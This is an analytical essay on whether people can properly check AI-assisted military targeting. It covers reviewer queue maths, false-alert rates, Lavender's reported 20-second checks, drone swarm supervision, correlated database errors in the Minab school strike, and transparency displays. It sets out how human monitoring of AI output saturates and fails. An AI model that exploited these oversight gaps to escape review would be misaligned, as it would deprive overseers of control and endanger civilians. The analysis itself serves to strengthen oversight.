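If each check takes a minute on average, one person can check 60 items an hour (μ = 60). When 50 items arrive an hour, the average time from an item's arrival to the end of its check (W) is six minutes. When 57 arrive an hour, it is 20 minutes.

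| Items per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to clear an item | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes | 1 |
| 42 | 70% | 3.3 minutes | 2.3 |
| 50 | 83% | 6 minutes | 5 |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes | 19 |
| 59 | 98% | 60 minutes | 59 |

Raising the workload by 14%, from 50 to 57 items, more than triples the delay. At 60 or more, the queue grows for as long as items keep arriving.

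The model assumes one reviewer who checks items in order, without breaks, and never speeds up under pressure. It also assumes that items arrive independently, that the time per check varies widely around the average, and that the pace has been steady long enough for the queue to settle. If every check took exactly a minute, the delays would fall to 3.5 minutes at 50 items an hour and 10.5 minutes at 57. In battle, delays could easily be longer, because a drone that finds one vehicle often finds the rest of its column within seconds.

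*Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on reviewing AI output where errors are costly, gives a simpler rule. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) holds that proper review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of items that need review in a given period, L the reviewer's time per item, and C the total reviewer time available. A headquarters that breaks this rule cannot be checking everything properly. But one that obeys it may still be too slow, since 57 one-minute checks fit into an hour and yet leave each item waiting for 20 minutes on average. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy for more than 70% of the time. In this example that happens at 42 items an hour.

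Reviewers who fall behind can shorten the queue by checking less carefully. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. After promotion, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. An officer with more recommendations than he or she has time to check carefully is under similar pressure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation" and warns that it can last a long time before any visible failure. A supervisor who tracked only the queue's length might think the reviewers were coping.

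Reviewers can clear items faster by sharing a queue. If two reviewers each receive 50 items an hour and an item takes six minutes on average to clear, including waiting time, having both draw from a single list of 100 items an hour cuts the average to about 3.3 minutes, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. NASA researchers have studied a similar arrangement in which a few pilots jointly manage many remotely piloted aircraft. Saephan and Sadler (2025) note in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* that the pilots then have to keep switching attention between aircraft. Staff who share a queue would face the same problem, since an officer may pick up a target that a colleague had been following.

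### Why most alerts can be wrong

The number of alerts to check, and the share of them that are right, depend heavily on how rare real targets are. Suppose that 1% of the objects in a search area are real targets. A detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of the real targets, and 95% specificity, meaning that it correctly ignores 95% of everything else. Out of 10,000 objects, it flags 90 of the 100 real targets and 495 of the 9,900 others. The share of alerts that are right is

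90 ÷ (90 + 495) ≈ 15%.

If half of the objects were real targets, about 95% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. The 15% figure is low because real targets are rare, as missiles were for Patriot in Iraq.

The 585 alerts would take one reviewer nearly ten hours at a minute each. Raising the detection threshold would reduce the work. If that lowered sensitivity to 70% and raised specificity to 99%, there would be 169 alerts, 41% of them correct, and the reviewer could finish in under three hours. But the detector would miss 30 real targets instead of ten.

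Even a good reviewer will approve some false targets. Suppose the reviewer rejects 90% of the false alerts and accepts 95% of the true ones. About 86 real targets and 50 false ones get through, so more than a third of the approved targets are wrong. A second check using a different source of information, such as radio intercepts, could remove most of the remaining errors, but it would take more time.

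These rates are invented, and armed forces rarely publish real ones. In one set of tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps did so 84% of the time. Those figures are some years old, and we can't use either to calculate the share of alerts that were correct without knowing how many real targets the test images contained.

### The 18th Airborne Corps

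The corps's targeting cell is the most cited example of software replacing staff. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a CSET study based on interviews and a visit to an exercise, Probasco (2024) reports that the cell's roughly 20 people matched the performance of the more than 2,000 in its counterpart during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Breaking Defense (2025) that the smaller team could "match and even exceed that performance".

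Neither account describes how anyone measured performance or gives an error rate. The smaller cell achieved its results in exercises that end with live fire at practice targets, while the larger one was fighting a war. The 20 people also relied on software that at least 21 companies helped to develop. The reduction in headquarters staff is probably large, but the comparison doesn't establish that 20 people can check targets as carefully as 2,000 did.

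Army leaders hope eventually to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour. With a cell of 20 people, that leaves

20 × 3,600 ÷ 1,000 = 72 seconds

of one person's time for each decision. This assumes that all 20 do nothing but review targets and that only one person looks at each. Keeping them below the 70% limit on busy time would reduce it to about 50 seconds.

The goal is easier to defend than this average suggests. Probasco defines the decisions as "choosing and dismissing targets", so some of the 1,000 would be dismissals, although the Army Times headline *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* could give the impression of 1,000 strikes. If the alerts came from the detector in the last example, about 850 of the 1,000 would be false. Dismissing each of those in 20 seconds would leave about six minutes for each of the other 150. However, the staff don't know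 in advance which alerts need the longer check, and they could miss a missile launcher that looks like a lorry if they dismiss it quickly.

The 1,000 decisions an hour are an aspiration, but machine output is already rising. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who has written a book on Maven, says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 afterwards (GZERO Media, 2026). "Process" might mean anything from detecting an object to preparing a strike. If a person spent two minutes on each target, review would take 167 hours a day, which would occupy 21 people working eight-hour shifts, up from about four before. Manson argues that people are losing the ability to cross-check, a concern that has become more pressing since the deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

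### Lavender

The best-known claim about very short checks comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. Democracy Now! puts the number marked at up to 37,000. In the passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, one intelligence source said the human was often a "rubber stamp". The source normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was male. Abraham also reported that early in the war, officers had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

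The Israeli military denied this and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It said in a reply quoted by The Conversation that "analysts must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts partly consistent, since in both a person acts after the software produces a name, but they differ on what that person does. The military's statement describes a rule, which units may not have followed. The 20-second figure comes from one anonymous source, who may not have been typical. However, The Conversation also cites an earlier report in which an Israeli intelligence official called human review of every AI-generated target "not feasible at all". Computer logs of how long reviewers kept each file open could settle much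 of the dispute, but the military has not published any.

If the 20-second account is accurate, the check would have caught very few of the errors that mattered, because confirming that a target is male does not show whether he is a militant. +972 reported that the army believed Lavender to be wrong in about 10% of cases, which would be 3,700 of 37,000 people. Each error could also kill many people besides the man misidentified. Fortune (2024) repeats +972's reports that the army tended to bomb people at home and accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative.

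The workload alone would not have required 20-second checks. At that speed, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At ten minutes per name, 30 people could finish in the same five weeks, which a large intelligence service could probably manage. Reviews of several hours each would have been much harder to staff, but the army could then have marked fewer people or attacked more slowly. The length of the check therefore depended on policy as well as workload.

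### One person and a hundred robots

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran the OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme to test whether small units could use large swarms of drones and ground robots in cities. At its final exercise, in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, one team's commander wore a virtual-reality headset and directed the swarm using a three-dimensional model of a mock town. The robots searched buildings, found simulated enemies and went after high-value targets. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can.

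Researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. Only 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, about 3%, crossed the threshold for overload, and the longest spell of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It happened during a communications failure, when the team had switched to 30 virtual vehicles and the commander was struggling to issue orders, so the size of the swarm was evidently not the main cause.

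Workload also rose when commanders had to pick vehicles one by one, which one commander said left no attention for "any higher level tasks". The same commander said "We were flying blind" about a period when the team kept giving orders even though position data was at least half a minute out of date. On the day that distinguished visitors watched, the commander was trying to keep as many vehicles moving as possible, and 16% of estimates showed overload while the visitors were there, compared with 5% after they left.

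The evidence has some serious gaps. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it every week. Their headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload, probably a large part of the job, from an average in a model of a different task. Other people swapped batteries, watched for safety and passed on instructions. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a different OFFSET team that divided the human work into five roles. One person converted the plan into orders for the swarm, and another monitored the network and the robots' health.

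The trial also involved little of the checking that makes targeting slow. Printed tags represented enemies, civilians and bombs, and the robots' cameras could read them easily. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that more recognition errors might increase the workload. OFFSET is good evidence that a trained person can direct a hundred robots, but it provides very little evidence about whether that person could verify a hundred identifications.

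### Ways to check more

OFFSET's commanders managed so many robots mainly by batching, or giving one order to a whole group. Julie Adams told Oregon State University that the commanders selected plays and made small adjustments, much as Miller and Parasuraman had proposed. In the fan-out example, an operator who can run seven single drones could run seven groups of ten, or 70 drones, if each group needed attention no more often than a single drone does. But if any drone's problem interrupts the operator, and problems occur at random, a group of ten needs help every 12 seconds on average. Fan-out then falls to 12 ÷ 20 + 1 = 1.6 groups, or 16 drones. Batching therefore depends on software that handles most problems without interrupting the operator, as OFFSET's did when it replaced drones whose batteries were low.

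A reviewer can also check recommendations in batches. If ten proposed strikes rely on the same weather forecast, the reviewer can check the forecast once for all ten. Approving ten vehicles as a single convoy is riskier, because the group may include an ambulance.

Review by exception saves more time than a 30-second veto, which is of little use to a reviewer who needs a minute to check. The software handles the cases it scores as certain and sends the rest to people. If it sent the corps's 20 staff only 200 of the 1,000 decisions each hour, they would have six minutes for each. Nobody would see the other 800, and a 2% error rate among those would mean 16 mistakes an hour.

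The saving depends on whether the software is least confident where it is most likely to be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's to bring each to 76% reliability. A headquarters that compared only accuracy would have missed that one system needed about a third more staff time for review. An enemy can also exploit review by exception with decoys that the software confidently misidentifies.

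Sampling means checking a random selection and using it to estimate the error rate of the rest. It suits work that staff can correct later, such as labels on a map, and it can reveal that a detector has got worse since the weather changed. It cannot catch an error about a particular target outside the sample. Small samples also give only rough estimates. If a reviewer checks 100 items and finds no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%.

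Machines can check every recommendation. Conventional software is good at confirming that a target is in range, isn't on a no-strike list and has no friendly unit beside it, if the data are current. A second AI model can review the first model's judgements. If the first is wrong 5% of the time and the second catches 80% of its errors, the error rate falls to 1%. But if half of the errors come from data or training that the two models share, and the second misses all of those while still catching 80% of the rest, the rate falls only to 3%. Using a different supplier's model would help less than using a different sensor, because two models given the same old photograph can both miss a change since it was taken.

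Software may help reviewers most by finding evidence for them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote code. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks and didn't produce evidence that would have exposed them. A targeting officer could make the same mistake by spending six minutes rereading the file the software based its conclusion on. A tool that fetched the newest image of the building and the date of each record would make the review more useful and might shorten it to three minutes.

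## How errors spread through connected automation

The Air Force's model of battle management has 13 steps. If software performed each step correctly 97% of the time, and its errors were independent, the probability of a run with no errors at all would be

0.97¹³ ≈ 0.67,

or about two in three. To make the whole chain 97% reliable, engineers would have to make each step about 99.8% reliable. A good test result for one tool is therefore weak evidence about the workflow that contains it.

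Some errors do little harm. If the software places a lorry ten metres from its true position, the rockets will probably hit it anyway. Later steps also stop some errors. An optimiser that receives a position in the wrong hemisphere will find no battery in range, and somebody will look into it. Plausible errors in the correct format spread much further. A program that matches weapons to targets will accept the label "bridging company" whether or not the lorries belong to one.

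### Three checks that count as one

Steps often fail together, for example when fog degrades every camera at once. A chain of steps completes more runs correctly when its failures coincide than when they are independent. If all 13 steps failed on the same 3% of runs, the other 97% would be entirely correct. Shared failures are much worse for a series of checks, because a second check is useful only if it can catch what the first one missed.

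Suppose 20 of every 1,000 records on a target list are wrong, and a check catches 80% of the wrong ones. The table gives the average number of wrong records left.

| Number of checks | Each check uses separate evidence | All checks use one database |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 4 |

In the last column, the second and third reviewers read the same entry as the first and have the same reasons to believe it. Across 13,000 targets, three checks against separate evidence would leave about two wrong records, while three checks against one database would leave 52. Most real checks fall between these extremes.

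This problem is older than AI. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had proposed the target believing it was a Yugoslav military supply agency, whose location it had worked out from street addresses and an outdated map. Reviewers then checked the location against several databases, including lists of places to avoid. The embassy had moved there in 1996, but none of the databases had its new address, so every check missed the error for the same reason.

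A connected headquarters is more exposed to this kind of error because its purpose is to let every program use the same data. When the cells kept separate records, the records often conflicted, which was a nuisance but sometimes revealed a mistake. In a connected system, the intelligence file, the map symbol and the software's recommendation may match only because all three come from one entry. A connected system can also spread a correction as fast as an error, provided that someone finds the error and can change the original entry.

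### Data that look better than they are

A record can become wrong without anyone making a mistake. If, hypothetically, 2% of military sites changed their use each year, about 18% of the entries in a ten-year-old list would be out of date (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Staff expect an old report about a bridging company to be wrong because the company moves within hours. They may not expect this of an old report about a building, which stays in place when its occupants change.

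Connected tools can also remove the uncertainty from a report. An analyst at the river might write "possible bridging company, based on one image", but if the database has only a field for the type of unit, the next program receives "bridging company". Yes-or-no thresholds have a similar effect. Suppose the software is 80% sure what the trucks are, 90% sure they are still there and 90% sure no civilians are nearby. If it marks anything above 75% as confirmed, the commander sees three confirmations, although the probability that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 65%, assuming they are independent.

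An enemy will try to put false data into the chain. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of American rocket launchers, and Ukrainian officials said that Russia fired cruise missiles at them. A drone and a satellite may both photograph such a decoy clearly, so two sensors can share an error as easily as two reviewers can. A radio intercept would be a better second source, unless the enemy has also put a transmitter beside the decoy. Camouflage and weather can instead cause systems to miss real targets. According to Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven usually identifies objects with about 60% accuracy, but this falls below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. A developer told the paper that automatic targeting in Ukraine captures fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged.

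When jamming cuts a link, a map may keep showing the last position it received. A patrol walking at four kilometres an hour covers 1.3 kilometres in a 20-minute outage, which could take it from a safe place to the edge of a strike. The software could stop the workflow until the link returns, but the enemy might cross the river in the meantime, and could halt the whole headquarters by jamming. If the workflow continues with old data, the people approving the strike need to know that the patrol's position is 20 minutes old.

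### The Army's security memo

Poor security can also make the shared data unreliable. In a September 2025 memo, the US Army's chief technology officer rated an early prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, built by Anduril, Palantir and other companies, as "very high risk". Reuters and Breaking Defense reported on the memo in October. According to the memo, the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. Any authorised user could access all the applications and data, whatever their clearance.

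The system's applications all draw on one layer of data. An intruder who changed a friendly unit's position there could mislead the artillery, supply and map applications at once. Without a record of what users did, staff who later noticed the false position might be unable to find out who entered it or what else that person had changed. The memo's findings imply this risk, but nobody has publicly reported such an attack on the prototype.

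The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, replied that the memo was part of a process for sorting and fixing security weaknesses, and the Army said it had dealt with the critical ones. Anduril called the findings an outdated snapshot. That is a reasonable answer for an early prototype, since reviewers are supposed to find such flaws before soldiers depend on the system. However, the Army doesn't appear to have published an independent test of the fixes.

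### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and a pharmacy next to it in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, and at least 95 wounded. It identified victims by name and reconstructed family trees. A UN fact-finding mission also reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

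Other totals are higher. A U.S. Senate (2026) letter cites reports of at least 175 dead, about 120 of them children. Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media's toll of 168 children and 14 adults. Airwars's figure is a minimum, so it does not rule out these higher totals.

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility for the Iran school strike. An initial military investigation found that American forces were likely responsible, as Reuters first reported on 5 March (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. On 19 May he said that the full investigation was "coming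 to an end" (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*). It was still unpublished in late October, and no official finding seems to have come out by early December.

In September, the UN mission concluded that American forces had aimed at the school and had not hit it by accident while attacking the base next door. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's finding of "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The conclusion that American forces aimed at the school fits the evidence of an outdated record. If planners believed that the school was a naval building, they would have aimed at it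 deliberately and hit the wrong target even with an accurate missile.

### From the wall to the launch

The school building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth. In images from December 2025, *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) identified people in front of the school and what appeared to be new paint on its walls. Those images came from a commercial company, so recent evidence was available well before the war.

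American databases still described the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, which is the best-established part of the case. The images prove that the site had changed, and officials told several news organisations that the military's record had not. Accounts of the rest of the record's history come mainly from unnamed officials.

According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an intelligence analyst flagged the change in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the description in the database. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, adds that the images used were seven years old.

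The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, although the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out the database's long-standing problems in 2020. Better automation might have helped. If the analyst's tool had been able to send the change to MIDB, or just mark the old entry as disputed, anyone who opened it in 2026 could have seen that it was in doubt.

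The old description reached Central Command through the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which had labelled the building as a target, according to Gizmodo's summary of a New York Times report. As of March, investigators did not fully understand how the mistake had passed between the two organizations. The DIA's label and Central Command's target file would have looked like two confirmations, but they were a single piece of evidence if one was copied from the other.

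Senior commanders may have known that the evidence was old. In July, CNN reported that the military's target-development platform contained alerts about outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). According to Common Dreams, three sources told CNN that senior officials had received messages saying the intelligence behind the target list "needed to be re-vetted". Two of the sources said the commanders went ahead for "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists. If this account is right, the warning passed through every automated step, and people then overrode it. The military has not confirmed the account.

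At least two further checks could have caught the error. Target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, is optional under American doctrine. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the review included vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

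Human reviewers would also have looked over the targets 24 to 48 hours before the strike, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for image-recognition software to compare old and new satellite pictures. Military experts did not know whether anyone had asked for this comparison.

Semafor argues that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new pictures with old ones. Checks on a single source fail this way because a reviewer who rereads the file reaches the same conclusion as its author. Semafor's argument is harder to reconcile with CNN's account, in which the system contained warnings about old intelligence. Perhaps the warnings reached commanders but not the reviewers, or perhaps so many targets had warnings that the reviewers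 began to ignore them. The unpublished investigation may contain the answer.

### Maven's part

The evidence that Maven contributed to the strike is weaker than the evidence about the database. According to Gizmodo, officials told The New York Times in March that AI was an "unlikely" cause and that human error was probably to blame. Bloomberg's investigation in September attributed a larger role to the software. According to Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry described a chain of failures that included outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes.

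The Pentagon says that Maven doesn't select or remove targets by itself. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. Both statements are compatible with Bloomberg's report, because Maven could have recommended a building based on its database entry and a person could then have approved it.

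The Decoder reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the campaign. But there is no public evidence that Claude or any other model examined current images of the school and mistook it for a naval building.

An officer working by hand from the same database could have chosen the same building, much as the CIA chose the embassy in Belgrade, so AI probably did not create the error. But software may have made the error harder to catch, because it let the command prepare more targets than its staff could properly check before the deadline. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) likewise argues that AI systems "amplify and institutionalize existing failures" by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement.

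In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports former officials as saying that the systems had largely performed as programmed, but that the people behind them might be unable to keep up. This is a weak defence of the software if its designers had not programmed it to look for signs that a site had changed. It also doesn't excuse the commanders who set the pace. They had some time to recheck the targets before the campaign began, and the Minab building was a fixed target.

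The military may not have the records to establish what Maven contributed. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a spokesperson told Airwars and The Independent that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in a different deadly strike. If Central Command's logs for 28 February are equally poor, even the full investigation may not be able to determine Maven's role.

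### Who was left to check

Staff cuts could explain some of the weakness in human review. Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. NPR (2026) reported that Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's wider effort by about 90% and dismissed many military lawyers, but its reporter said NPR could not say the strike was a direct result of the cuts. ProPublica describes how officials dissolved the civilian-protection mission. Its staff had included a veteran targeting specialist who had also investigated war crimes for the UN.

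Specialists in civilian harm would provide an independent check if they looked at different evidence, such as school lists and local websites, instead of rereading the target file. It is unknown whether a team of ten would have examined this building. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that he could already barely find people for targeting jobs in 2017. He said the field had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, so the recent cuts are not the only explanation. He also said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

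### Learning from the strike during the war

Other old records may have had the same fault, so Central Command needed to learn from the strike while its campaign continued. American battle damage assessment has three stages. The first two indicated that the United States had hit the school, and Cohen's sources said staff had finished them within a week. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but nobody had ordered this review by early July. The sources also said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, although these findings might have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes.

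A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the Pentagon wanted an independent investigation to replace the third stage because the first stages had shown that the strike needed a thorough inquiry. The investigation then took longer, the official said, because the failures went back years and involved several layers. The need for independence is a fair reason to keep agencies that might be at fault out of the investigation, but a weaker reason to withhold practical lessons, such as a warning to recheck old entries, from people who were still planning strikes. Orenstein (2026) argues in *When Intelligence Fails* that the law of armed conflict requires the military to learn from the strike and prevent another.

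Cooper told the Senate that Minab was the only incident of civilian casualties he knew of in more than 13,600 strikes, according to a New York Times report in the Miami Herald. That is a rate of about 0.007%. The Times noted that investigations by human rights groups and news organisations contradicted his suggestion of a nearly perfect record. So low a rate would be surprising if many records on the target list were more than ten years old. The figure probably reflects how few errors the command had acknowledged, which makes it a poor basis for deciding how much checking the next target list needs.

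### What Central Command changed

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. It made dozens of changes to Maven with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more publicly available information about civilian activity, and staff must do more to review and update planned targets before commanders authorise strikes.

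With these changes, Maven would probably have detected the problem at Minab if it had compared the database entry with images of the site. The wall, the separate entrances and the play area were visible from above. The Decoder reports that targeting experts have proposed automatically checking targets against services such as Google Maps. Even seven-year-old images should have been enough, because the wall and the entrances were in place by early 2016. A check of the written entry alone would have failed again, however advanced the model was.

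The new flags should also be more useful than a warning about age. If most of the records on a list are old, a warning on every old record does not help staff tell a school from a barracks. Suppose a list has 1,000 old records, of which 20 describe sites that have changed, and new software flags 90% of the changed sites and 5% of the others. Staff would then have 67 buildings to examine closely, 18 changed and 49 unchanged, and two changed sites would remain unflagged. They could examine that many buildings before a planned campaign, and "there is a playground here" is a much more specific reason to stop than "this record is ten years old".

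Public information can also be false or incomplete. An enemy could label a barracks as a school on an online map, and a real school in a poor district may not appear on any map. It therefore makes sense to use this information to send targets back for human review, not to approve or remove them automatically.

Detection might not have stopped the strike. If CNN's sources are right, commanders went ahead despite one kind of warning and could have done the same with another. It is unclear from public descriptions of the new system whether a flag blocks a target until someone resolves the flag or only appears beside the target.

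Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. This restriction is sensible because a model that could rewrite them might spread its own mistakes to every system that uses them. But unless a person corrects the original entry after each flag, the old description will remain and may reappear in the next target list or in another system that lacks Maven's new checks.

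## Designing displays, procedures and training that keep people informed

The flags that Central Command added to Maven will help only if the officer who sees one understands it and has the time and authority to act on it. That depends on the display, the procedures around it and the officer's training. Researchers have tested displays much more than procedures or training, and mostly on students.

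### Showing what the machine is doing and why

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. It applies Endsley's three levels of awareness to the software a person supervises. Level 1 is what the software is doing or proposing, level 2 is the reasoning behind this, and level 3 is the predicted outcome and its uncertainty. In the river example, level 1 would be "fire rockets at the trucks". Level 2 would add that the rockets can hit in six minutes and the guns in nine, and level 3 that the strike has a 90% chance of success but the patrol's position is uncertain.

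Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the idea with participants who directed several kinds of uncrewed vehicle. For each mission, software recommended one plan and offered a second. Its recommendation was wrong in three missions out of eight because of outside information, such as intelligence or the commander's intent. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reports the results:

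| What the display showed | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | About 76% | About 55% |
| The plan and the reasons for it | 87% | 67% |
| The plan, the reasons and the uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

With five good recommendations for every three bad ones, the share of correct choices rose from about 68% to 86%. Participants took no longer to decide and did not report a higher workload.

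Later experiments have reproduced only part of this result. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students choose between two vehicles in 200 missions, with advice that was right 75% of the time. A fuller display showed how the software had calculated each vehicle's score. It raised acceptance of good advice from 86% to 91% and sped up correct decisions by about a second, but rejection of bad advice barely changed, from 72% to 73%. With the fuller display, the students trusted the software more and agreed with it more often, which helps when most of the advice is good.

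The same laboratory then found no clear gain in accuracy in two further experiments. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled these with four earlier ones and found that fuller displays helped overall. The gain again came from accepting good advice, not from rejecting bad advice. A broader review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, was more favourable. It examined 17 experiments, about half of them military, and found a promising effect on both awareness and performance when people responded to proposals or supervised the software. Results varied with the task and the display.

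For a strike, rejecting bad advice matters most, but that part of Mercado's result has been the hardest to repeat. This is possibly because Mercado's display named the doubtful item, for example "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", while participants in the later experiments had to notice that a symbol was missing from a graph or that a number was wrong. Mercado's explanations were also always accurate, even when the advice was not. If a headquarters had a false entry in its database, it would get a clear explanation of a conclusion drawn from that entry.

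Only one of the five early studies that Bhaskara reviewed measured situational awareness, using questions like those in SAGAT. In that study, showing participants the predicted outcomes improved their comprehension and projection. When the display also showed uncertainty, the improvement was no longer clear, perhaps because participants had too much to read.

### Confidence, age and source

Confidence scores, which could tell an officer when to check more carefully, have had mixed results in experiments. In the 2024 experiment, half of the students also saw whether the software was "somewhat" confident (60%) or "highly" confident (90%), and overall they did no better than the others. They rejected 74% of the bad advice when confidence was lower but only 64% when it was high. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no benefit from confidence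 ratings in a simulated ship-collision task. In an earlier study of icing decisions, a continuously updated confidence display made pilots less prone to automation bias. But Tatasciore and colleagues note that many of those pilots disagreed with all low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

Showing the age of data can also confuse people. Bhaskara describes an experiment in which software recommended changing a convoy's route. When it gave a reason, such as dense fog, participants accepted fewer bad recommendations. When the display added that the report was an hour old, the benefit disappeared. An hour-old report of fog may no longer be true, and participants had no help in judging whether it was.

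A display should show the date of a seven-year-old image, and it should probably also show what may have changed since then. For a patrol that has lost contact, the map can replace the dot with a circle covering everywhere the patrol could have walked since. For a building, the display can put the newest image beside the one that analysts used to identify it. The display should also group records by their original source, so that three entries copied from one report appear as one piece of evidence. Reading this information takes a few seconds, but engineers have to keep track of where each record came from, which older databases may not allow.

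Designers often put such details behind a button to avoid clutter. In the 2025 experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues let students choose whether to open the fuller display. They opened it on 41% of missions, and no more often when a mistake would cost them more money. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 students never opened it. The date of the last image should therefore appear on the target card itself.

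### Alternatives to a single recommendation

Another approach is to give people the analysis without recommending a choice. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* with 142 students and software whose recommendations were right 82.5% of the time. Without a recommendation, students were slightly better at spotting faulty information (94% against 93%), but they chose the right vehicle less often (85% against 89%) and took longer (17.4 seconds against 16.1). The extra second hardly matters, but the loss of accuracy is a fairly strong argument against removing recommendations altogether.

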